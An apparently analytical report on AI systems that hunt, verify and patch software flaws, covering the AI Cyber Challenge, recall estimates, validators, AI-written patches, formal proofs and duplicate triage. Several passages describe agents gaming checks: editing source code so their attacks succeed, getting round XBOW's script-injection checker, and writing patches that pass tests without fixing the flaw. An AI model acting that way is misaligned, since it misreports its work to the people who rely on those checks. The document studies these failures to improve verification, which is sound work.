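When test organisers plant flaws in a program, they know exactly how many they planted, and no model can have read about them. The largest test of this kind is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran for fully automatic systems. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs with planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

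The 86% counts a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the contest's records, gives each team's scores. A system earned between one and two points for each input that demonstrated a flaw, with more for a faster submission. The winner, Team Atlanta, earned 79.6 points this way, so it must have demonstrated at least 40 flaws. If all of those were planted, the best single system found between 63% and 86% of the planted flaws.

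The contest was easier than an audit in some ways. For 30 of the 63 flaws, the systems could narrow their search to a particular code change of 163 to 1,407 lines. The scored programs also came with fuzzing harnesses, small test programs that feed input to the code. A flaw counted as demonstrated only if an input made the program crash or behave abnormally in some other detectable way, which favours flaws that are easiest to prove. Each team also had a generous budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

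Some flaws went unfound because the software doing the search broke down. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' total scores to stability. The network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems partway through the contest. Team Atlanta's system failed on every task from POI, a Java library for office documents, where the organisers had planted seven flaws. It kept signalling that it was running, so nothing looked wrong from outside.

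Cloudflare has had the same problem in its own audits. When the model provider has a temporary fault, the error can arrive as ordinary text, and the controlling program then records a task that never ran as one that finished and found nothing. Cloudflare now treats any hunting agent that reports no findings as suspect and runs it again. A benchmark on small samples would never reveal these failures, which are unrelated to a model's ability to recognise a flaw.

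The final is best read as a record of the state of the art in August 2025, because the models available then were much weaker than today's. *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports a newer test by the AI data company Appen, in which the best of 21 models found a little over 60% of 141 human-verified flaws. Appen built the test from the source code of deliberately vulnerable web applications, and counted a flaw as found only if the model named both its type and its location. The 60% is for a single model, so it is more comparable with Team Atlanta's score than with the 86%.

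### What repeated runs add

A single run of Cloudflare's first audit tool, which found about half of what several would, tended to turn up the simpler flaws. This matters a lot for how quickly repetition pays off. If $p_i$ is the chance that one run finds flaw $i$, and runs are independent, then $k$ runs together find on average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

of the $N$ flaws present. Consider two programs where a single run finds half the flaws. In one, every flaw has a 50% chance of turning up. In the other, half the flaws are easy (90%) and half are hard (10%).

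| Runs | All flaws equal | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |

In the second program, the second run finds only nine new flaws for every hundred present. An operator could easily conclude that the search is nearly complete, though 41 of the hundred are still undetected. Cloudflare sends agents back to thinly covered areas until the agents stop reporting findings. That is a sensible way to decide when to stop searching, but a lack of further findings is weak evidence that the code is clean. Cloudflare seems to agree, since it publishes no estimate of the flaws it misses and calls any recall figure for a real codebase "entirely speculative".

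Other tests show how much the benefit of repeated scans varies. According to PentesterLab (2026), the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws, and most of the models found substantially more flaws in three runs than in one. For missing permission checks, however, Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* reports that leading commercial models found almost the same flaws on every scan, so their coverage stayed at about 15% of the total however often they ran. Open models reached 19% to 26% over repeated scans, but they found the additional flaws in only one or two runs out of five.

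A model may also miss a particular flaw every time. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by the company Vidoc on a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. A single run of Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have been more useful than another ten runs of GPT-5.4.

### Three models on the same code

In November 2026 the company Echo published a comparison of three models, which Mitchell (2026) describes in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same harness and the same version of three widely used open-source projects, two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 distinct issues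 remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models each, and 100 by a single model each.

Of the 121 issues on the pooled list, 1 was found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by only one. The models averaged about 48 issues each (143/3), or 39% of the list. This probably overstates recall, because the list omits any flaws that all three models missed. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project, and GLM-5.3 found issues that neither of the others reported. GLM-5.3 cost $22, compared with $303 for Mythos.

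The true overlap between the models' findings may be higher than these numbers. If one run finds only about half of what several would, two runs of the same model would also differ a good deal, so some of the difference that Echo attributes to the models may be a difference between runs. Mitchell's account includes no comparison of runs from the same model. False positives that survived the checks would also lower the measured overlap, because a mistaken report is likely to come from only one model.

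It is hard to judge how many of the 121 issues are real. Mitchell describes one validation process for all three models but doesn't say that people checked the issues, so most are better treated as candidates. Echo ran automated tests on the 55 that the models had rated high or critical and confirmed 31 at high severity. Echo also has a commercial interest in the result. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes it as a software supply chain company, and its co-founder told Mitchell that running several models is only the beginning, because someone must still develop, test and deliver the fixes.

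An agent can also miss a flaw by looking at the right code and deciding there is nothing to report. GLM-5.3 rated one of the issues critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Echo's tests put it at low severity. GPT-5.6 Sol had evidently examined the relevant code, so more runs or better coverage wouldn't necessarily change its decision.

The security firm SRLabs also ran four models on two codebases and found that together they found much more than any one model did. But in Li and colleagues' test, Codex and Claude Code found many of the same flaws. Those agents were looking for one specified kind of flaw at a time, which probably made their searches more alike.

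### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The overlap between two searches can give a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one search finds $a$ flaws, another finds $b$, and $m$ of them are the same. If the searches are independent, the second search's finds are a fair test of the first. The first search found $m$ of those $b$ flaws, so its recall is about $m/b$. Its $a$ finds are then that share of the total, which gives

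$$\hat N = \frac{a}{m/b} = \frac{ab}{m}$$

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, the simplest form of capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents has the numbers needed to try it. The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities in the projects' core code, and the swarm found about 133 there, half of its 266. Twelve were the same. The estimated total is

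$$\hat N = \frac{21 \times 133}{12} \approx 233$$

The two searches together found $21 + 133 - 12 = 142$ different vulnerabilities, so by this estimate they missed about 90 others. The swarm's recall in the core code would be 12 out of 21, or 57%, and the independent agents' recall 12 out of 133, or 9%. The overlap is so small that chance alone makes these estimates imprecise. The 95% interval for 12 out of 21 is 37% to 76%, which corresponds to a total of roughly 175 to 365 vulnerabilities.

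Chance is a smaller problem than the estimate's assumptions, some of which the experiment probably violates. The estimate assumes that every report describes a real flaw, but only an arbiter agent judged the swarm's findings. False reports that appear in only one search raise $a$ or $b$ without raising $m$. If a fifth of each search's findings were false and all 12 shared ones were real, the estimate would drop from 233 to about 150. The estimate also assumes that someone recognises whenever two reports describe the same flaw. Each missed match makes $m$ smaller and the estimate larger.

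Independence is harder to satisfy. Some flaws are easier to find than others for any agent, and agents from one model tend to behave alike. Both of Anthropic's searches used Mythos Preview. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the chances that the first and second search find flaw $i$, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. For a large number of flaws, the estimate comes out near

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\operatorname{cov}(p,q)}{\bar p\,\bar q}}$$

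where the covariance is positive if the same flaws are easy for both. Take a program with 100 easy flaws, which each search finds 80% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each search finds 90 flaws, and 65 of them are the same. The estimate is $90 \times 90 / 65$, or about 125, although the program contains 200. Together the searches found 115, so the operator would believe that ten flaws remained when the real number was 85. Flaws that neither search could ever find don't affect the calculation at all.

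The bias reverses if the two searches concentrate on different parts of the code. This may have happened to some extent in Anthropic's experiment, because only the swarm could choose where to search. The figure of 233 illustrates how the method works and how much could remain after a search with 266 finds, but because the bias could go either way, it is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Echo's results are similar. If its three models had found equal numbers of issues, the average pair would have shared about eight, and the same formula would give an estimated total of about 300 issues, compared with the 121 on the list. That estimate would be too high if any of the 100 issues that only one model found were false positives.

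Despite these problems, a small overlap is a useful warning. If two searches of the same code find real flaws but few of the same ones, many more probably remain. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that few remain, because two searches that miss the same kinds of flaws could also produce it.

### High recall from flagging almost everything

A detector can also reach high recall without being able to tell flawed code from fixed code. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) presents a system of four agents, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that examine code for security, correctness, performance and style. The system flags code if either the security agent or the correctness agent raises a concern. Rajan tested it on 202 samples of real Python code from PyVul, a collection of published flaws and their fixes. A hundred samples contained a flaw and 102 were fixed versions. The system had a recall of 82.7%,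 slightly above the best earlier result on PyVul, but its precision was 48.8%. Flagging every sample would have given a precision of 49.5%.

Rajan's system flagged 83% of the flawed samples, but it also wrongly flagged 86 of the 102 fixed ones (84%), so its verdict was almost worthless as evidence that a sample contained a flaw. By comparison, a program that flagged all 202 samples without analyzing them would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.5% (100 out of 202).

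Rajan explains that the flawed and fixed versions often differ by a single call that checks the input, and that the model reacts to the dangerous operation, which is present in both. With a stricter, weighted vote, the system flagged fewer samples but was hardly better at telling the two versions apart. It flagged 38% of the flawed samples and 35% of the fixed ones.

This also casts doubt on what the extra agents contributed. Recall rose from 65.7% with the security agent alone to 82.7% with all four, and Rajan presents the gain as evidence that flaws show up in several dimensions of the code. But when one objection is enough to flag code, adding an agent that objects at random would also raise recall. Rajan gives no false alarm rate for the security agent alone, so readers can't tell how much of the 17-point gain was real detection.

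Rajan argues that the trade is still worth making for valuable code, because a missed flaw can lead to a breach while a false alarm only wastes an engineer's time. That is a reasonable argument for accepting some false alarms, but here the engineer would have to review almost every sample, and the flags wouldn't help in choosing where to start. Rajan also cites results for GPT-3.5, an older model that other researchers had trained further on labelled examples. It did better on PyVul, with nearly the same recall (81.3%) and a precision of 63.9%.

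The agents in Li and colleagues' study can't have reached their recall in quite this way, since they had to point to the right place in a large project. Codex raised 163 warnings and found 66 flaws in the C and C++ projects. But the researchers tested only the flawed versions of those projects, so we don't know how many of the same warnings the agents would have raised after the flaws were fixed.

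## How a finding is verified

An engineer has to work out which flags from a system like Rajan's are right. Companies that run AI audits use six main kinds of check for this, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code looks up the cited files | Invented files and paths | Any misreading of real code |
| Another agent tries to disprove the claim | Overlooked safeguards, weak arguments | Mistakes that both agents make |
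| A different model judges the claim | Some mistakes particular to one model | Mistakes that many models share |
| A reproducer runs on the untouched code | Behaviour that doesn't occur | Real behaviour that harms nobody |
| An expert reviews the finding | Unrealistic attacks, trivial effects | Misunderstandings about how people use the software |
| The maintainers decide | Intended behaviour | Flaws that the maintainers misjudge |

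The ranking is approximate because the checks don't all test the same thing. A reproducer shows whether the code behaves as the agent claims. Experts and maintainers also judge whether that behaviour matters, as curl's maintainers did.

### Checks that only read the code

Cloudflare first uses ordinary code, not a language model, to check that the files and paths in a candidate exist and that the proposed patch and test have no syntax errors. This removes invented references, which now seem to be a small part of the problem. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes 20 false positives from the agents of GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for flaws in open-source software. All 20 pointed to real code and came with sound evidence, so a check for invented files would probably have removed none of them.

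A separate agent then tries to disprove the claim. Cloudflare doesn't let the agent that found a candidate grade it, because that agent would confidently approve everything it had written. The share of candidates rejected at this stage has dropped from 40% to 11%, which the company attributes to better preparation by the agents that map the code. A more lenient reviewer would also reject fewer candidates, so the drop alone doesn't show that the candidates improved.

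GitHub also splits the work into two tasks. The first suggests kinds of flaw that are likely in each part of a program. The second starts without the first task's reasoning and audits each suggestion. The audit rejected 864 of 1,003 suggestions, or 86%. This rate is limited evidence of the audit's rigor, because many suggestions were only guesses about what might be wrong and were presumably easy to dismiss.

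Cloudflare passes the surviving candidates to another system that runs on a different model. Its judging agent can search the company's wiki, tickets and configuration to find out whether an attacker could reach the code in production. This extra information may matter more than the change of model, since even models from different developers make many of the same errors.

A model can be badly wrong about whether a problem exists or has been fixed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judged that new tests had repaired 7 of 8 faulty programming tasks, but running the code confirmed only one repair.

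### How a reproducer can mislead

A reproducer gives other people something they can observe, so they don't have to rely on a model's opinion. Cloudflare treats a candidate as fake if it has no working reproducer, and Baxevanis doesn't count a candidate as a finding until its reproducer works for someone who didn't write it. But an agent can write a test that passes for the wrong reason as quickly as a good one. Cloudflare and the Ethereum Foundation describe several ways this happens.

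An agent may edit the source code to make its own attack work. Cloudflare prevents this by running every test against the original code.

Other tests prove something trivial. In one of Cloudflare's examples, an agent reports a critical vulnerability because its test shows that a function for executing code does execute code. A clean copy of the code doesn't help here, because the behaviour is real. Cloudflare therefore makes each hunting agent state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses before it can file a candidate. A claim that someone with write access to a database can write to it doesn't meet this requirement, because the attacker crosses no boundary.

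GitHub's agents apply a similar rule. One agent found that people with read-only access to a document could make an editable copy of it. It dismissed the inconsistency because those people could have copied and pasted the text anyway.

A crash may also occur only in a debug build, the version programmers use during development. Debug builds often contain extra checks, such as one that stops the program when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. In the version that users receive, the number wraps around to a small value and the program keeps running. Checkers can avoid this problem by building and running the software as its developers ship it, in one fixed environment that they all use.

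The environment can also hide real flaws. For example, one vLLM flaw appears only when Python runs in its optimised mode, which skips a safety check. A reproducer run in ordinary mode would fail, and a checker might wrongly conclude that the flaw didn't exist. A lab therefore needs to test the configurations it uses, which may differ from the default.

Finally, a reproducer can use an input that could never arise. The agent builds an internal value by hand and passes it directly to a function deep inside the program, although every route open to an attacker would reject that value earlier. Baxevanis requires each candidate to name an entry point that an attacker can reach, then separately checks whether the attack works in a normal configuration. Cloudflare's example of good evidence is a parsing loop of about thirty lines that an agent compiled and tested. Such a test can show that the loop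 reads memory incorrectly, but someone still has to establish that outside input reaches the loop in that form.

#### When the threat model or environment is wrong

At both Cloudflare and GitHub, an agent writes the threat model. If it wrongly marks an input as trusted, later agents will all make the same mistake of rejecting real flaws that depend on that input. GitHub's agents struggle most with desktop applications, because it is often unclear whether other programs on the same computer count as trusted. The same is unclear for programs that run models locally.

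Requiring a reproducer also discards real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. Cloudflare's agents can request tools they lack, and they have done so 25,472 times across 128 repositories. An agent trying to confirm a flaw often needs a particular operating system or build environment. If the agents had been unable to request these, some suspected flaws would have failed verification and looked like false positives.

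Logic errors are hard to verify because it is difficult to decide what the test should look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes these errors as conflicts between the software's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work. A checker has to make the rule explicit before a test can show that the program breaks it. Baxevanis says that agents are poor at finding flaws where each step is valid but the order is wrong. The Ethereum Foundation's agents suggest sequences of steps to try, and a purpose-built test program runs them.

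### XBOW's validators and "zero false positives"

XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, uses ordinary code rather than a language model for the final check. The agent supplies evidence in a fixed form, and the code tests it. In an August 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt said that simply asking a language model whether a flaw was real gave very high false positive rates. Dolan-Gavitt allowed that models might become able to check their own work.

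The strongest evidence is a canary, a long random string that XBOW plants where an attacker should not be able to read it, such as in a file on the server, a database or another user's private profile. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly gained access it should not have, because it could hardly have guessed the string. Canaries also rule out a mistake made by one agent that was free to run its own commands. It misquoted a command, read the password file on its own machine, and took this as proof that it could read files on the target.

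XBOW can't plant canaries on a website without the owner's cooperation. For some kinds of flaw, its checker uses a browser to open the address the agent supplies and looks for the effect the agent claimed. Agents got around the checker for injected scripts three times. In one case, the checker didn't confirm that the address led to a web page, so the agent passed by submitting an address that was itself a script.

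#### What a stricter check costs

Dolan-Gavitt uses a flaw that lets outsiders read a server's files to show how the required evidence changes the results. An agent could prove the flaw with a request that returns one well-known file. This requirement is easy to meet but lets through more false positives. XBOW could instead require a program that returns any file the checker specifies, which is harder to fake. But this stricter check would reject some real flaws because they expose only certain files or are awkward to turn into a general program.

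A checker that rejected every candidate would have no false positives, so that count alone doesn't show whether a checker keeps the real flaws. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are real. A lenient checker might pass 45 real flaws and 19 false ones, for a precision of 70%. A strict checker might pass 30 real flaws and no false ones, but it would reject 15 real flaws that the lenient checker would have kept. The operator would see a list without false positives and have no record that those 15 were real.

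A checker that makes no errors in a test may still make some later. If it correctly rejects all $n$ false candidates in the test, its true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 100 false candidates, that limit is about 3%, which would allow up to 300 false positives in a scan that produced 10,000 false candidates.

The talk's title, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, is fair if it claims only that the agent obtained a secret string it was not given. Obtaining the string does not prove that the software should have kept it from the agent. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that even with canaries, intended behaviour can produce "a certain kind of 'false positive'". Many home storage servers, for example, deliberately let their users read every file. The same problem arises in AI software, as with the notebook in InfraScope's false positives,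 which is designed to run its user's code.

The choice of validators also affects which flaws an audit reports. XBOW scanned packaged web applications from the public library Docker Hub and reported 174 vulnerabilities, with about 650 more issues waiting. Just over half of the 174 were flaws that let attackers inject scripts into web pages, which a browser can confirm automatically. Missing permission checks are much harder to validate this way, so XBOW had to plant canaries by hand to look for them. At GitHub, where people make the final decision, access-control problems made up 38 of the 139 findings that the agents marked as vulnerabilities, more than any other kind. The two teams searched different software, so their checking methods probably explain only part of the difference.

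### Review by experts and maintainers

GitHub Security Lab published an audit in which AI agents used GPT-5 models to check 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users and no stated focus on AI infrastructure. The agents reported 139 findings. After duplicates were removed, 91 remained, and the lab's experts inspected all of them.

| Verdict by GitHub's researchers | Findings | Share |
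|---|---|---|
| Could not reproduce, so a false positive | 20 | 22% |
| Too minor to report | 52 | 57% |
| Serious enough to report | 19 | 21% |

Precision is 78% if every issue the researchers could reproduce counts as real, and 21% if only the reported ones do. As with curl, most of the sorting was about how much a defect mattered.

The false positives often depended on circumstances outside the code. For example, browsers block some injected scripts, but an agent that reads only the application's source won't see this protection. In other cases, the software had several layers of login checks and the agent overlooked one. GitHub regards these as mistakes that a human auditor could also have made. An expert can catch many of them by trying the attack on a realistic installation.

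Verifying a finding may take some work. One agent reported that Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform, accepted any password in a particular kind of deployment. The researchers found this hard to believe, so they built a test installation of that kind and wrote their own code to log in, which worked. A reviewer who dismissed findings that seemed implausible might have discarded one of the most serious ones.

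GitHub later added an automated step to remove minor findings before people see them. It filtered out about half of the low-severity findings, but it also marked as low severity a couple of borderline vulnerabilities that the team had reported. GitHub therefore prefers a more inclusive setting, which leaves its researchers with more findings to read.

In *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), GitHub's Peter Stöckli says that a researcher still checks every report before a maintainer receives it. Each report includes a demonstration of the flaw, and the researchers usually send reports from their own accounts, answer questions and help test the fix. Stöckli credits this combination for a 95% fix rate. The rate covers only reports that passed the team's review, so it doesn't measure how often the agents are right. The researchers' help also partly explains the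 rate, since maintainers are more likely to fix a problem when someone else does some of the work.

A maintainer's verdict is the best evidence of whether a behaviour is intended, because the maintainer usually helped decide what the software should do. But maintainers can misunderstand a report, especially if they receive many bad ones, and they sometimes fix harmless defects because the change is easy. They may also never reply. XBOW reported a flaw in the mapping software MapProxy, which it had also seen on real servers, and had received no response after 90 days.

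### Whether the patch works

Many auditing systems attach a patch to each finding, but the patch can be bad even when the flaw is real. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that AI patching tools can stop a crash without fixing the bug that caused it. The test that reproduced the crash would then pass, and the flaw would appear to be gone.

In August 2026, Off-by-1 Labs, the research team at password-manager company 1Password, published FLAWED, a large test of AI-written patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities. Two were in AI software: Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The others were in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim and the messaging software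 ActiveMQ.

The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose official fixes required complex changes. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each model worked under three sets of constraints, such as writing a patch in one attempt or improving it with feedback from a test. For each set, the researchers used nine different prompts and collected 20 patches per prompt, so the total was

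$$2 \text{ models} \times 6 \text{ flaws} \times 3 \text{ settings} \times 9 \text{ prompts} \times 20 = 6{,}480$$

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports overall results for 6,080 attempts, after excluding 400 in which the model appeared to look up the official patch. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures.

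| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw exploitable and added a new one | 2.2% |

By this count, 53.9% of the patches failed on security grounds, and only about a quarter were clean. More than a third of the patches in the table's top two rows were also fragile. For Spring AI, both models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input but left the unsafe component in place, where a different input might still reach it.

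#### How far to trust the 26%

The 26% is an average over good and bad instructions. Of the patches, 31% were clean when the models received only correct information about the flaw and its fix, compared with 15% when they received wrong information. Even the 31% may understate what a well-run agent can do. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts prohibited testing or told agents to apply the wrong fix, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited the results.

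The Trail of Bits review also found that 86% of the patches it counted (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit, but Trail of Bits says this rate greatly overstates how many flaws were repaired. The two figures cover different sets of patches, so the gap between them isn't a precise error rate, but it suggests that blocking the supplied exploit is weak evidence of a complete fix. Trail of Bits has a stake in the dispute because Mierczuk and colleagues criticise two patches from its partnership with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which is described in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

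GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each graded their own patches and the other's, and the researchers averaged the two grades. They looked for disagreements to pass to human reviewers, but an error that both models made would not have produced one. The headline figures don't account for these shared errors, so the true share of clean patches could be higher or lower than 26%.

The study also has no proper human baseline. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, points out that in the two projects where the study allows a comparison, the first human fix was also defective. In a small pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people working alone succeeded in 7 of 16 patching attempts, and people with language models in 8 of 16. Many of the failures in both groups were timeouts. The tasks differed from 1Password's, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but writing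 a correct security patch is evidently hard for people too.

AI patches often fail in other tests too. Wheeler reports that on PatchBench, a set of 213 repair tasks in C and C++, the best agent solved 59%, and every agent failed on 67 of the tasks. PatchBench checks that a patch fixes the underlying flaw and preserves the program's functions, and it includes measures to keep models from relying on remembered fixes.

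Flaws in AI software may be even harder to repair. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* found that existing methods repaired an average of 25.8% of flaws whose exploit involves a language model. The rate was higher for other flaws in AI software and highest for conventional software. Correct patches for the flaws involving a model also changed more lines, with a median of 43 compared with 14 for other flaws in AI software. The extra changes were in code that controls what the model's output can do, where a patch has to block the attack while preserving the product's intended functions.

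Cloudflare accepts an automated patch for review only if the relevant test fails before the patch and passes after it. The system blocks the patch if it finds that something else has broken, and a person must review every patch before it goes into the product. Many of the incomplete fixes in 1Password's study could still pass such a test, so catching them depends largely on whether the reviewer looks for other routes to the same flaw.

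### What a machine-checked proof adds

These checks all start from a flaw that someone has reported or tried to repair. A proof can rule out a particular kind of flaw in a program, including flaws nobody has reported. In formal verification, a specification states precisely how the program should behave, and a mathematical proof shows that the program satisfies it. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

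Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies this to the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had fuzzing harnesses. Claude turned these test programs into proofs, each of which covers every input $x$ up to a fixed size:

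$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } |x| < 64\text{ MB}, \quad \text{the test program exits normally on } x$$

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions at 239 entry points.

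Trying to prove a program safe also exposes flaws, because the proof can't succeed while the program contains one. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. The proofs total about 180 million lines, too many for any person to review, but people only need to examine the specifications and assumptions.

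The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, and to a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. Most servers use other processors, for which the compiled code is different. The proofs also cover only the code that the test programs run, so they don't cover a library function that no test program calls.

A proof that a program doesn't crash also doesn't show that it enforces permissions correctly. A server could give one customer another's conversations without ever crashing. Proving that this can't happen would require a specification of who may see what, which many projects have never written. Anthropic's team went beyond crashes in at least one case. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. Most of the permission rules in an agent framework have no equivalent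 standard to check against.

A valid proof can be useless if its specification is wrong. Baxevanis has seen agents write statements that are true regardless of what the code does, or weaker than the property they were supposed to capture. The proof checker accepts these because the reasoning is correct. Anthropic's approach reduces this risk by starting from existing tests with a simple, fixed property. The risk is greater when a model writes both the specification and the proof.

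In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. This led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the timing of parallel operations. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but argue that the exercise doesn't show that the toolkit is correct. A checked proof applies only to the model of the software and the properties that someone chose to state. As proofs become easier to write, choosing those properties takes up more of the work.

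A formal description may also not match the code that actually runs. Baxevanis reports that more candidates survive checking in some formally verified code, where the proof covers a model of the program and the developers only assume that the deployed code matches it. Anthropic and Theorem avoid much of this problem by working on compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the same approach for x86, the processor type in most servers. The security firms Zellic and V12 have proved how a complete Linux program for x86 behaves from start to finish, which they believe is the first published proof of its kind. The proof covers one program, and x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V, so a lab can't yet expect similar proofs for a whole inference server.

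## Duplicates, triage and repair: what each report costs

After scripts, agents and reproducers have filtered an audit's findings, people usually still have to decide which ones are real, new and urgent. This triage often costs far more than the search itself. Duplicates add to the cost because someone may have to understand a report fully before recognising that the flaw is already known.

### Three kinds of duplicate

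An audit may report the same flaw twice, for instance when two agents reach it from different files. Two tools or teams may also find the same flaw independently, or the maintainers may already know about it and may have fixed it.

An operator can remove duplicates within its own audit because it holds all the reports. Duplicates between teams are harder to prevent because disclosure is private at first, so often only the maintainers can see that two reports match. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) links curl's duplicates to several people running the same tools.

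Duplicates are sometimes published. In GitLab's entry for a vLLM security advisory, *GHSA-vrq3-r879-7m65* (2025), the entire description is now a note that the advisory duplicates another.

Users may not know about a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), an update from the security company Chainguard, describes a programme that has collected more than 40,000 findings across more than 500 open-source projects. Chainguard chose about 50 for its first disclosures. Developers had already fixed all of them in the current versions, sometimes years ago, but nobody had filed a CVE. Telling the maintainers would achieve little, but companies that still run old versions are exposed, and their scanners can't flag the flaws.

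If two teams find the same flaw within weeks of each other, that is also a reason to fix it sooner, because an attacker could well find it too. Valsorda (2026), who formerly led the security team of the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that attackers can run the same models as defenders, so keeping a flaw secret protects users much less than it used to.

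### Why duplicates are hard to recognise

Comparing titles or file names catches only some duplicate reports. Two reports of one flaw can name different files, because one agent may blame the function that accepts a bad input while another blames the function that later fails on it. A single file can also contain several unrelated flaws. Cloudflare found these checks inadequate and built dedicated agents to compare findings.

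The public list of bugs from Trail of Bits' project with OpenAI shows how hard it can be to spot duplicates. Two entries for Scapy, a tool for working with network traffic, have titles that differ by only one word, so a text comparison would probably match them. Another four describe traffic from the database PostgreSQL stopping a capture, but each is worded differently, and one is rated more severe than the others. These four look like the same flaw, though titles alone can't prove it.

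Eleven of the list's entries for vLLM report that a user's request can change image-processing settings so that a small image uses far too much memory or computing time. One describes the problem in general, and the other ten describe it for particular model families. The eleven entries could be one flaw or eleven, depending on whether the maintainers can fix the problem with one limit in shared code or need a separate limit for each family.

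Cloudflare's agents use roughly this test when they check whether a single fix would close several findings. The rule is sensible for engineers because it counts the repairs they have to make, but it also means the number of flaws can depend on how the maintainers choose to fix them.

Having a model compare every pair of findings quickly becomes impractical. For $N$ findings, the number of pairs is

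$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

so doubling the findings roughly quadruples the comparisons. A hundred findings make 4,950 pairs, and the 13,841 findings in Cloudflare's system make about 96 million. At an assumed cost of one cent per comparison, checking them all would cost almost $1 million.

Cloudflare avoids this with ordinary code that indexes each finding by its files, functions, security boundaries and unusual words. For each finding, the code makes a short list of others that share some of these, and an agent reads only that list. With ten findings on each list, the total would be about $1,400 at the same assumed price. This method can miss duplicates, because two reports of the same flaw that share no indexed term would never appear on each other's lists.

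### Cloudflare's stage counts

Cloudflare published the following lifetime totals in June 2026. They cover its own code, not AI infrastructure. Agents made the decisions at each stage.

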